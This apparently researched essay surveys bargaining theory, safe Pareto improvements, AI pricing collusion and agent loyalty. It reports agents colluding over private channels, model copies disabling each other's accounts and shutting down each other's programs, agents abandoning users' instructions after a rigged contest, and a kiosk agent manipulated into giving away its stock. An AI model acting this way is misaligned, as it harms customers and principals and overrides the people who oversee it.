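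A surrogate goal does not protect Bob from extortion. He still loses the market whenever his agent gives in, and Alice still wastes money when it refuses. Threats may be just as frequent as before. The surrogate goal also does nothing if Alice ignores it, for instance because she does not understand it, and runs the advertisements anyway.

### What safe Pareto improvements require

Bob's agent has to respond to the substitute threat as it would to the real one. Alice would go back to threatening Bob's business if the agent gave in less often, and Bob would lose the market more often if it gave in much more often. Alice also has to be able to verify how the agent will respond, because Bob would like her to waste her money on a threat that his agent secretly ignores.

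For a truce to help, it must not make Bob feel safe enough to bargain more aggressively. In the demand game, suppose A and B agree that if both demand High, a truce will replace the conflict and give each of them 20. If each still demanded High 40% of the time, each would expect 45.2 instead of 42. But the truce makes High more attractive. In the new symmetric equilibrium, each demands High two-thirds of the time, and both do so in 44% of cases. Each then expects only 36.7, less than the 42 they expected without the truce.

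The truce is safe only if the agents continue to bargain as though a clash would leave them with nothing. One version of this condition, which DiGiovanni calls "participation independence", is that an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side joins the scheme. A stricter version is that the agent makes the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that the other side would not join. Researchers have not settled which version is necessary. The stricter one would be harder to meet, because a developer who expects a surrogate goal to protect it later may already be taking more risks. DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

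*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that bargain as usual but renegotiate if their demands are incompatible. For example, two AIs might honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The paper gives conditions under which each agent would choose such a program for itself and would end up no worse off than if it had conceded completely. In the demand game, that would guarantee each side at least 30 after a clash. But the conditions are demanding. The agents must choose their programs independently and be able to check how each other's programs would have behaved in other situations. They must also not expect those who refuse to take part to bargain harder against those who do.

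In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) propose another scheme, in which the two sides sell an outsider, in advance, the resources that a clash would otherwise destroy. In the demand game, A and B would announce High or Low and bind themselves to act on the result. If both announced High, they would give the whole 100 to the outsider instead of fighting. They would still get nothing from a clash, so they would have no reason to change their demands. An outsider who expects a clash 16% of the time would pay up to 16 for this arrangement. If A and B split that payment equally, each gets 8 in addition to the 42 it already expected, for a total of 50, which is as much as if they never clashed.

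The outsider must have no influence over the bargaining, because it profits from a clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also require that A and B make no other commitments before the sale and do not learn the price until they have finished bargaining. Otherwise they could raise the price by making a clash more likely, or use the price to guess each other's plans.

When several safe Pareto improvements are possible, the two sides may disagree about which to use. In simulations with randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that safe Pareto improvements were possible much more often when players could pay each other. Payments also tended to make choosing among the improvements harder, because the players could divide the gains in more ways. The players then face the original bargaining problem again, this time over how to share an improvement.

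### Tests on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They had GPT-4 draft threat scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand, leaving 101. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an advertisement or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In the substitute version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The model had to give in or refuse, and the researchers wanted it to give in equally often to both versions.

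Simply explaining surrogate goals in the instructions worked poorly. Training GPT-3.5 on examples of the desired behaviour worked much better, as did using three separate steps, in which a model checked for a substitute threat, rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and responded to the rewritten version. The last step didn't include the substitute threat, so the model couldn't ignore it as harmless.

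The surrogate goal could also distort an agent's behaviour when nobody is making a threat. For example, an agent might start campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. In more than 1,200 situations without a threat, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained model.

These results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and the experiment covers only the target's side, so it doesn't show whether a threatener would trust the surrogate goal or switch to the harmless threat. Real targets also have more than two options. If Bob could respond to negative advertisements by running positive ones, it is unclear what his agent should do when Alice threatens to burn money instead. In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Surrogate goals cannot fix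 this problem, and Oesterheld and colleagues had to instruct the models not to give in to pointless threats.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda is less concerned with installing surrogate goals now than with preventing AI systems or their developers from ruling them out by mistake. DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help, but that this is not certain enough given the possible damage. The agenda proposes to test current models for several kinds of failure:

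- They recommend or make irreversible commitments that would prevent a safe Pareto improvement later, including when a user asks for such a commitment.
- They fail to suggest a safe Pareto improvement when one would clearly help.
- They misunderstand the idea even after reading an explanation, or reject it because of mistakes about the other side's incentives.
- They are overconfident about questions on which experts disagree.
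- They make high-stakes decisions without looking for such options, even though they have enough time and the right tools.

The tests would begin with ordinary conversations, then move to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. The Center also wants to find out whether simple measures improve a model's behaviour, such as giving it reading material on the subject. DiGiovanni expects clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and is unsure how much the results will reveal about future systems.

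Some rules that exist for good reasons could prevent an AI from adopting surrogate goals. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, a developer forbids its AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached, and thinks this would add little risk. But the AI would have to judge for itself whether the change was a surrogate goal and whether humans were unreachable, and a system with bad values could misuse that judgement.

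## Bargains with many parties, and bargains at others' expense

A deal between two parties needs both of them, so neither can leave it to the other and still benefit. In a larger group, people can benefit from a bargain without contributing to it, or be harmed by one they had no say in. A group may therefore fail to agree on something that would benefit all its members, while a few of them easily agree on something that harms the rest.

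### Ten neighbours and one silencer

Suppose the factory's noise does 10 of damage to each of ten neighbouring households instead of 100 to one. The silencer still costs 65, so if all ten share the price, each pays 6.50 and gains 3.50. But households that pay nothing also get the quiet. Any six households lose only 60 from the noise, so at least seven have to pay. If exactly seven do, each pays about 9.29 and gains about 0.71, while the other three gain 10 each. Every household would therefore rather be one of the three that benefit without paying, which economists call free-riding.

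Dixit and Olson (1997) argue in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* that economists had overlooked what voluntary bargaining involves. People first decide separately whether to take part, and then the participants bargain with each other. Even if Coase's conclusion holds for those who take part, it doesn't ensure that everyone will.

In the silencer example, an efficient outcome is still possible. If exactly seven households take part, none of them wants to leave, because the deal would collapse and that household would lose its 0.71. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to take part, because no household gains by taking part alone. Since the ten households are identical, nothing determines which three get to stay away. If they all choose at random with the same probability, then in equilibrium each takes part about 16% of the time, and at least seven do so only about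 once in 4,000 attempts.

The efficient outcome is also fragile. If taking part requires time and effort worth 0.75 to each household, seven payers would each be worse off, and if there were eight, any one of them could leave and still get the silencer. The factory stays noisy, although a surplus of 35 would easily cover the time and effort of all ten. Dixit and Olson found in their own model that even very small transaction costs can rule out the efficient equilibrium. AI agents might remove those costs, but the group would then again face several possible outcomes, most of them bad.

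Suppose a contract has each household pay 6.50 only if all ten sign. A household that refuses gets nothing, provided the other nine have committed in advance not to go ahead without it. Without that commitment, the nine can still buy the silencer for 7.22 each and gain 2.78 each. The group may then need compulsion, such as a local tax that charges every household 6.50. Dixit and Olson outline a kind of coercion that restores efficiency.

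### Staying out of a deal to get better terms later

Defenders of Coase can object that nobody owns the quiet in such examples, so the rights are not well defined. They can also ask why people who talk freely would not choose one of the efficient equilibria. Ellingsen and Paltseva answer both objections in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (2011) with the example of an electricity cable whose owner can refuse access to anyone who has not paid.

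Two families live on an island without electricity. A high-quality cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a low-quality one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. They do best by buying the better cable together, and each gains 8. But family A can refuse to contribute and negotiate for access once family B has bought a cable. If they then split the value of A's access equally, B gains 4 from buying the better cable and 5 from buying the worse one, so it buys the worse one. A gains 10, more than the 8 it would have got by cooperating.

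B would like to do the same to A. If both refuse, neither gets electricity, so the families are playing Chicken, like the agents who choose between high and low demands. One of the economists used to rent a house on such an island, and his landlord did not want to contribute to a cable that the neighbour wanted.

The example assumes that A can ignore B's offers and cannot make an offer of its own before B buys. Ellingsen and Paltseva consider the second assumption debatable. In their later model, presented in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, two players always reach an efficient outcome. With more than two, some situations have only inefficient equilibria if participation is voluntary. AI agents could make it easier to stay out of the bargaining, since a principal can instruct its agent to ignore every message about the cable.

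Real groups sometimes do better than these models suggest. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) reviewed actual bargains over environmental problems and found that most involved more than two parties. It is less clear whether those bargains were efficient or only better than no bargain.

### Hold-outs

A free-rider expects the deal to go ahead without them. A hold-out knows that it cannot, and demands a high price for agreeing.

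Suppose each of the ten neighbours has a right to quiet, and a silencer would cost the owner 135. The noise costs the neighbours 10 each, or 100 in total, so it is now more efficient to put up with it, and the owner wants to buy permission from all ten. He pays nine of them 10 each. Without the tenth neighbour's consent, that 90 is wasted and he still has to spend 135 on a silencer, so the tenth can ask for almost 135. Even if they settle on 72.50, halfway between 10 and 135, the owner will have paid 162.50 in total. That is more than the silencer would have cost, so an owner who foresees this will not start buying permission.

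AI agents could help by negotiating with all ten neighbours at once and making every payment conditional on all of them signing. The owner then loses nothing if one refuses, and nobody gains by signing last. But the owner and the ten neighbours still have to divide a surplus of 35. If each neighbour asks for 14, only 4 more than the noise costs them, the deal fails because the total is 140 and the owner will pay at most 135.

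The owner also can't tell a neighbour who is holding out from one who works nights and really loses 30. Governments get around hold-outs by buying land for roads compulsorily at a price that a court or valuer sets, but this can force out someone who values their home at far more than that price.

### Three parties and no stable agreement

Some groups cannot settle even when everyone takes part and nobody has secrets. Suppose A, B and C can earn 100 by working together, any two of them can earn 70 without the third, and anyone left alone earns nothing. If all three split the 100 equally, each gets about 33, but A and B can get 35 each by leaving C out. C, who now has nothing, can offer B 40 to switch sides and keep 30 for itself. A can then offer C 35, and so on.

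An agreement can last only if every pair gets at least 70 from it. The three pairs' totals must then add up to at least 210, which counts each person twice, so the three together would need at least 105. They have only 100, so the core, which is the set of divisions that no group of parties could improve on by making a separate deal, is empty.

Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen used this idea against the Coase theorem in 1981. In their example, factories A and B pollute the air around a laundry, C. On their own, the three earn $3,000, $8,000 and $24,000. A and B can earn $15,000 by cooperating, A and C $31,000, and B and C $36,000. The efficient outcome is for both factories to close, because the laundry would then earn $40,000. But giving every pair at least what it could earn by itself would take $41,000. If the factories have the right to pollute, Aivazian and Callen argued, the result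 is "endless recontracting". If the laundry has a right to clean air, it can make them close, so the starting rights affect whether the outcome is efficient.

Coase, in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He worked through several rounds of recontracting and found that the firms' average earnings settled at about $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333. All three would earn more if the laundry paid the factories to close and the firms divided the $40,000 as $4,750, $9,750 and $25,500. They would therefore want a contract that lasts. For example, it could require a factory that reopened to pay the laundry $10,000 in each period, and require the laundry, if it made a separate deal with one factory, to pay the other $20,000.

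Ellingsen and Paltseva also reject the argument from the empty core, because an empty core shows only that this theory makes no prediction, not that the bargaining will fail.

Fast renegotiation makes the problem worse when agreements do not bind. In the example with 100 to share, two parties who abandon an equal split gain only 3.33 between them, so they stay if a new deal costs 5 to arrange and leave if it costs a cent. *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining* (Robson, 2012) makes the case more generally. But the effect depends on which deals are costly. If only the three-party agreement cost 5 to arrange, there would be just 95 to share, and the group would be even harder to hold together. *The empty core in the Coase theorem* (Guzzini and Palestrini) considers reputation as a deterrent to switching. An agent that changes partners every second may soon find that nobody wants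 to deal with it, provided that others can recognise it.

Binding contracts can stop the cycle, but they also reward whoever signs first. If A and B irrevocably agree to act together, they can earn 70 without C. Bringing C in still raises the total to 100. If the pair and C split the extra 30 equally, A and B get 42.50 each and C gets 15. The outcome is efficient, but C gets much less than the others because it was slow to sign. Every party therefore has a reason to find a partner before the others do.

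Requiring everyone's consent also prevents breakaway deals. *New insights on the Coase theorem and the emptiness of the core* proves that the core is never empty when a polluter is liable for the harm and may pollute only if all the victims agree. But requiring unanimity lets any one victim block the deal by holding out.

### Firms that automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI's effect on jobs. It models firms that save money by replacing workers with AI but lose sales because the displaced workers have less to spend. Each firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs, while its competitors bear most of the resulting loss in sales.

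Their illustrative figures correspond to a task that costs a firm $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost wage through a new job or benefits. The worker would have spent half of the unrecovered $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If seven identical firms share that loss equally, the firm that automated the task bears only $5 of it.

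Suppose the extra cost of fitting AI into a firm's work rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. Each firm then automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would earn more if each automated only 35%. The table shows each firm's gain in profit per task compared with no automation.

| What the firms do | Share of tasks automated | Gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| All seven decide separately | 65% | $1.63 |
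| All seven agree on restraint | 35% | $6.13 |
| Six agree on restraint | 40% for the six | $4.75 for each of the six |
| One stays out of that agreement | 65% | $9.13 for the outsider |

Workers also lose when firms automate this much, so both would gain from restraint. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider whether AI agents could negotiate that restraint. Agents that bargain for workers could win severance pay, which would make automation less attractive and give displaced workers more to spend. But severance pay would remove the problem only if it replaced all of the workers' lost spending. The rest of the harm falls on the owners of competing firms, who have no part in the negotiation.

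An agreement among all the firms could solve the problem, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give four reasons why it would not form. Each firm would gain by breaking it. The harm is spread so widely that no single negotiation is worth much. Firms cannot see how much their competitors have automated. And automation is hard to reverse, so punishing a firm afterwards would not undo the damage. They conclude that the obstacle is incentives rather than transaction costs, and recommend a tax on automation, which would be $30 per task in this example.

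This is a strong objection to the claim that easy negotiation is enough, but a weaker one to Coase, whose argument also requires binding agreements. In the model, an enforceable agreement among all seven firms would produce the best result for them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect a tax authority to measure automation through payroll records and audits, and firms could in principle agree to similar audits.

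Even with enforcement, a firm could gain more by staying out of the agreement, which is the problem Dixit and Olson identified. With these figures, a firm gains $6.13 per task by joining the other six and $9.13 by staying out. If the remaining firms kept restraining themselves whenever one left, no agreement among more than three of the seven would last.

The size of the problem depends heavily on the assumptions. If displaced workers found equally well-paid jobs, firms would not automate too much, and if the new jobs paid better, they would automate too little. The example also assumes that workers spend half their income on the products of one industry. If they spent 5%, firms would exceed the best rate by 3 percentage points instead of 30. A 50% share is more plausible for the whole economy, but then an agreement would have to include a vast number of firms.

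The basic version of the model also holds output fixed, so prices fall when workers spend less. An agreement to limit automation would therefore keep prices up, and competition authorities might reasonably ask whether the agreement was protecting jobs or profits.

### Harm to people outside the deal

Cheaper bargaining can make things worse if only some of the affected people can take part. Suppose the ten neighbours could pay the factory owner the 20 it would cost to redirect the noise towards a village across the river. The neighbours would save 100, leaving a surplus of 80 for the parties to the deal, but the 150 villagers would lose 1 each, for a net loss of 70. If organising would cost the neighbours 90, they do nothing. If agents reduce that cost to 5, the neighbours go ahead.

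The villagers would lose enough to make outbidding them worthwhile, but they first have to learn of the plan and overcome their own free-rider problem. Holcombe similarly describes politics as a process in which people with low transaction costs bargain with each other over public policy, while those with high transaction costs have to accept the results. If companies and wealthy people get capable agents first, bargaining may become easiest for the groups that already organise most easily. Some people, such as those not yet born, can't send an agent at all.

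An agreement between sellers to raise prices is the standard example of a bargain at outsiders' expense. If two firms make the same product for $10 a unit and agree to charge $15, both gain, but their customers lose more than the firms gain, because some customers stop buying a product they value at more than it costs to make.

### Collusion without an agreement

Sellers can agree on a price explicitly, by talking or signing something. They can also reach a high price by watching and responding to each other, which economists call tacit collusion.

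Fast agents make it easier for sellers to keep prices high, as long as the agents can see each other's prices. Suppose two sellers each earn $50 a month at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it takes all the customers and earns $100 a month until the other responds, after which a price war leaves both with nothing. If the response takes a month, the first seller gains $50 once and loses $50 in every later month, so it will cut its price only if it values next month's money less than half as much as this month's. If the response takes a second, the first seller gains almost nothing by undercutting.

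In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues published experiments with pricing programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't instructed to cooperate, yet they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so it was doubtful that the same would happen in a real market.

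Fish and colleagues found that agents built on the language model GPT-4 quickly reached high prices without communicating. Seemingly harmless changes to the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went, and their written plans often showed concern about starting a price war.

High prices alone do not prove that the agents have formed a cartel. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that a cartel also has to make undercutting unprofitable, and prices cannot show whether its members would punish someone who tried it. Agents might charge too much because they are bad at competing. This matters to a new competitor, who could easily win customers from agents that overcharge by mistake but may face a price war with agents that punish undercutting.

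### Which differences and instructions reduce collusion

Agents that differ might find it harder to settle on a common price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of patient agents sustained high prices, and that differences between the agents generally weakened collusion. A difference in model size could have the opposite effect, because the larger model held the price up and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also found that mixing different language models in a market does not reliably prevent collusion.

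Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, this instruction lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to the cost of production and below the normal competitive price in that market. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a warning lowered the prices set by agents built on DeepSeek-V3.1 but left them above the competitive level. Another study, reviewed in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found that a written prohibition did not reduce collusion, while an enforcement mechanism did. An instruction may work for one model and wording but not for another, and a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to look for wording that works.

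Garra also tested two measures that do not depend on the agents being willing to obey. One deducted the damages a seller could expect to pay for overcharging, which brought prices close to the competitive level. The other added an active new competitor and had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for that market. Garra describes this evidence as preliminary.

### Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents

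*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) includes a pricing game with three to eight sellers. All the agents bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

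When the agents had no direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the matching is weaker evidence of collusion than the messages are. Sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price if they competed fiercely, and Anthropic does not say how high the matched prices were.

*Colosseum* (2026) tested agents that were supposed to cooperate on a shared task but could use a secret channel to pursue another goal. Most models tended to collude when they had such a channel, but they often wrote plans to collude and then did not follow them.

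Anthropic attributes part of the risk to similarity between agents. Copies of the same model in the same situation tend to make the same choice. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of a project the same name. Similarity can help sellers keep prices high without communicating, but it does not always help agents cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all defected at the same time and lowered their own rewards.

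Groups of agents also had trouble pooling information, which many-party bargains often require. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts given to all four agents favored the worse option, but the group's combined facts favored the better one. Groups using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

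In another experiment, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language and at first without knowing about the others. Each soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began to disable each other's accounts and shut down each other's programs. Anthropic ran 120 conflicts with each model. Most conflicts between copies of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended, while 98% of those between copies of Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

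A truce between agents is not necessarily good for the people they work for. In many cases, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in. But several groups of Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which language made the software run best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The contest was a peaceful and fairly sensible way to settle the dispute, but the losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions without asking those users.

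### Frictions that protect outsiders

Some of the difficulties that prevent useful deals also prevent harmful ones. Members of a cartel have to find each other, agree on a price, notice cheating and trust people who would gain by cheating. Courts will not enforce their agreement, so they face the same commitment problem as a factory owner and a neighbour who cannot sign a contract. An employee may also report them. Agents that can read each other's programs could make a price agreement binding without a court, and they would not report it unless their developers had trained them to.

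Private negotiation may protect customers in some markets. When a seller cuts its price on a public website, competitors can respond immediately, but they may never learn about a discount that the seller's agent gives one buyer. If customers' agents negotiate confidentially, sellers will find it harder to notice and punish undercutting. Full transparency between agents would remove that protection.

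Competition law applies most easily to explicit agreements. The messages from Anthropic's pricing game would have been good evidence of price-fixing if employees had exchanged them. Agents can leave similar records, but investigators need access to them and must show that the firms are responsible for what their software agreed to. Tacit collusion is harder to address, because the law generally allows a firm to watch its competitors' prices and respond to them independently. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* notes that competition law targets agreements between people and may not cover agents that settle on harmful prices without an agreement.

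Regulators could make high prices less profitable without proving an agreement, as Garra's damages did. Damages that rise with the overcharge discourage each further price increase, unlike a fixed fine. But a regulator would have to estimate the competitive price, which Garra could calculate because the experiment specified the sellers' costs and the demand for their products. In a real market, firms know their costs better than the regulator does and have reason to exaggerate them. Regulators could avoid having to estimate the competitive price by making it easier for new competitors to enter, though this helps little where entry requires a factory or a licence.

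## Whether an agent bargains for the person it represents

A bad bargain can also harm the principal whose agent agreed to it. Suppose the neighbour's agent accepts a price of 110 for the silencer, although the noise costs the neighbour only 100. This could happen in four ways:

- The agent doesn't know the neighbour's preferences and thinks the noise costs them 130.
- It knows that the noise costs 100 but misjudges the deal, perhaps because it loses track of the limit during a long negotiation.
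- It serves whoever built it or pays for it, such as a developer that earns a fee on every sale.
- The owner's agent manipulates it into agreeing.

The neighbour loses 10 in every case, but no single remedy works for all of them. A longer interview would correct a wrong estimate of the neighbour's loss, but it would also give a disloyal agent more information that it could use against the neighbour.

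### What an agent learns about its principal

Telling an agent everything a person wants is as hard as writing a contract that covers every possible event, according to *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), which treats some gap between people's preferences and their agents' choices as inevitable. Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* reports that one participant in Project Deal ended up with a snowboard identical to one they already owned. Few people would think to rule out that outcome in a short interview.

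Project Swap, which Anthropic published in September 2026, measured how much agents miss about what their principals want. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then haggled on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books themselves so Anthropic could compare each agent's ranking with its principal's.

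The rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent put about 27 in the right order, compared with 22 or 23 from random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but agents this accurate could still make many disappointing trades. If people's tastes and the agents' estimates of them follow bell curves, 61% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. An agent that always got the book it ranked first would then improve on a random book by only about a third as much as a perfectly informed agent could.

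Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about the participants. When Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. But even a better negotiator can't act on a preference that never came up in the interview.

Agents could ask more questions, but answering them takes time. Suppose an agent is choosing between two books, with a 39% chance that its principal would prefer the one it ranks lower. If the wrong book is worth $5 less to the principal, asking is worth at most $1.95, which may not justify the interruption. If the agent is choosing between two flats with the same chance of error, and a mistake would cost $2,000, asking is worth up to $780. Agents could also study the principal's old emails and purchases, although a seller could use the same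 records to estimate what the principal would pay.

Buyers as a group can sometimes benefit when their agents depart from their preferences. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Koh and a colleague in which such mistakes lower market prices enough to leave consumers better off despite them. For instance, agents that refuse to pay more than $70 for something their principals value at $100 will miss some purchases, but a seller that meets enough of these agents may have to cut its price.

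### Errors in judging the deal

*The Automated but Risky Game* tested whether agents respect exact limits set by their principals. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba bargained over electronics, vehicles and property, each playing buyer and seller against every model. Both sides saw the retail price. The buyer's agent also had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The agents were instructed to reject any deal over budget or below cost. Budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, so the agents should sometimes have walked away.

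| Model | Went over budget as buyer | Sold below cost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

o3 was the best negotiator overall, but it went over budget more often than GPT-4o mini. The models overspent only for buyers whose budgets were below the retail price. Seller agents were most likely to sell at a loss when the buyer had the lowest budget, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5% of those cases.

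With larger budgets, buyers' agents tended to accept the first price within the budget, although they were instructed to get the lowest price possible. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budget levels. Some weaker agents instead kept haggling until the 30-round limit, even after the seller had named its lowest price.

The seller's choice of model mattered more than the buyer's. When the buyer used DeepSeek-R1, sellers with weaker agents received about 7% to 14% less than a seller that also used DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1 earned more than 13 times the total profit of GPT-3.5, partly because some models closed many deals at thin margins while others held out for high prices and closed few.

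These models date from 2022 to spring 2025. Later experiments by Bergemann and colleagues and by Liang and Xu did not repeat this test, but Liang and Xu's results also suggest that such errors depend heavily on the model. That still leaves a risk for someone whose phone runs a small model while a shop uses a large one.

### Whose interests the agent serves

An agent can understand its principal perfectly and still work for somebody else. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* explains Shahidi and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of agent. A "bowling-shoe" agent belongs to the platform where the transaction takes place, as rented shoes belong to the bowling alley. A "bring-your-own" agent belongs to the user, who can take it from one platform to another.

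Suppose two laptops suit a buyer equally well. One costs $800 and earns the platform a 2% commission, while the other costs $900 and earns it 10%. The buyer's own agent would choose the cheaper one. The platform earns $16 from that sale and $90 from the other, so its agent has a reason to recommend the $900 laptop. A buyer who would have paid $1,000 still gains from the purchase and may be happy with the service, without knowing that they paid $100 more than they needed to.

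Platforms' agents need little setup and can use the platform's own data and features. The platform also decides which other agents to admit. LaMontagne reports that in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon, which had accused Perplexity of entering its site without permission. Peyman Shahidi expects that companies' choices about access and regulators' decisions about which kinds of access to protect will determine which type of agent people use.

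An agent may not be loyal to the buyer who owns it, because its developer might take payments from sellers too. Hadfield and Koh also warn that a developer could profit by supplying competing firms with agents that are good at keeping prices high. A buyer could check an agent's recommendation by giving the same request to another company's agent. This would cost little, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that both agents shared.

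### Talking an agent into a bad deal

Even a loyal agent may give away too much under pressure. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, sellers' agents often asked early on for the buyer's budget. Many buyers' agents revealed it, despite instructions to keep it private unless disclosure was necessary. The seller's agent then based its price on that budget, sometimes going above the retail price, and the buyer's agent accepted. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini avoided paying more than retail, but every other model overpaid at least occasionally when it had a large budget.

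People can be more inventive. In November 2025 Anthropic let an agent called Claudius run a snack kiosk in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, where it ordered stock, set prices and haggled with customers in the office chat. According to a journalist's account in Globes, *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, the agent followed its rules strictly while only a handful of people were using it, before almost 70 journalists joined the chat.

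One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a giveaway. Another told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule he had made up. Within days Claudius had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing purposes", and had lost more than $1,000.

The journalists were enjoying themselves, and Anthropic had set up the experiment to find weaknesses. Someone manipulating agents for money would have more reason to persist and could automate attempts until one worked. That trick might then work on every other copy of the model.

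### Adviser, coach or delegate

Principals can protect themselves by making the final decision, but they may also reject good advice. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied this with the chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues used. Their 243 participants played three games in groups of three, with a different kind of AI help in each game. Players decided each turn whether to use the help, and could not tell whether the others were using it.

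Gemini 2.5 Flash provided all the help. The table compares each group's share of the maximum possible surplus with the 53.7% that groups without AI achieved in the earlier experiment.

| Kind of help | What it did | Players who liked it best | Players who used it for a proposal | Change in the group's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Suggested a move, which the player could change | 44% | 72% | +0.6 points |
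| Coach | Commented on the move that the player had planned | 15% | 62% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | Made the move itself, with no veto for the player | 19% | 65% | +8.4 points |

The remaining 21% would have preferred no help. Zhu and colleagues call the delegate's benefit to the group significant in their abstract, but it was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing three kinds of help. Individual players also gained an average of 2.8 points in the delegate games, though the statistical evidence for this gain was even weaker.

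Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call a human filter. In the adviser games, accepted trades that began with AI help gained the two traders a combined $3.20 on average, compared with $2.68 for trades that players proposed alone. But players often ignored or changed the adviser's suggestions and returned to cautious, even swaps, which they couldn't do with the delegate.

The delegate also seems to have helped players who weren't using it. Proposals that people made by themselves in the delegate games created $3.11 on average, well above the average in the adviser and coach games. Zhu and colleagues estimate that delegates raised the surplus of unassisted players by 21.6%. This is some evidence against the fear that agents would exploit people who negotiated for themselves.

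Time pressure is another possible explanation, besides the human filter. Each turn lasted only 60 seconds and the model took more than ten seconds to respond, so players with an adviser or coach had less time to think about its advice. The experiment also assigned every player's chip values, so the agent could know exactly what its principal wanted. In ordinary life, a person who rejects an agent's suggestion for a flat may know something that never came up in the interview. Keeping control may therefore be more useful there than it was in this game.

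### Why speed makes errors more expensive

If an agent overpays by $2 on every deal and closes one every ten seconds, it loses $5,760 while its principal sleeps for eight hours. A person who made the same mistake on ten deals a day would take 288 days to lose as much, and would probably notice much sooner. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade at a speed and scale that people can't directly oversee.

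Deals can also depend on one another. An agent that mistakenly sells a firm's spare stock may immediately spend the money on materials, rent a warehouse for them and promise a customer the finished goods. If the firm cancels the first sale an hour later, it may no longer be able to pay for the rest. A person negotiating the same contracts over a month could have noticed the mistake before signing the second.

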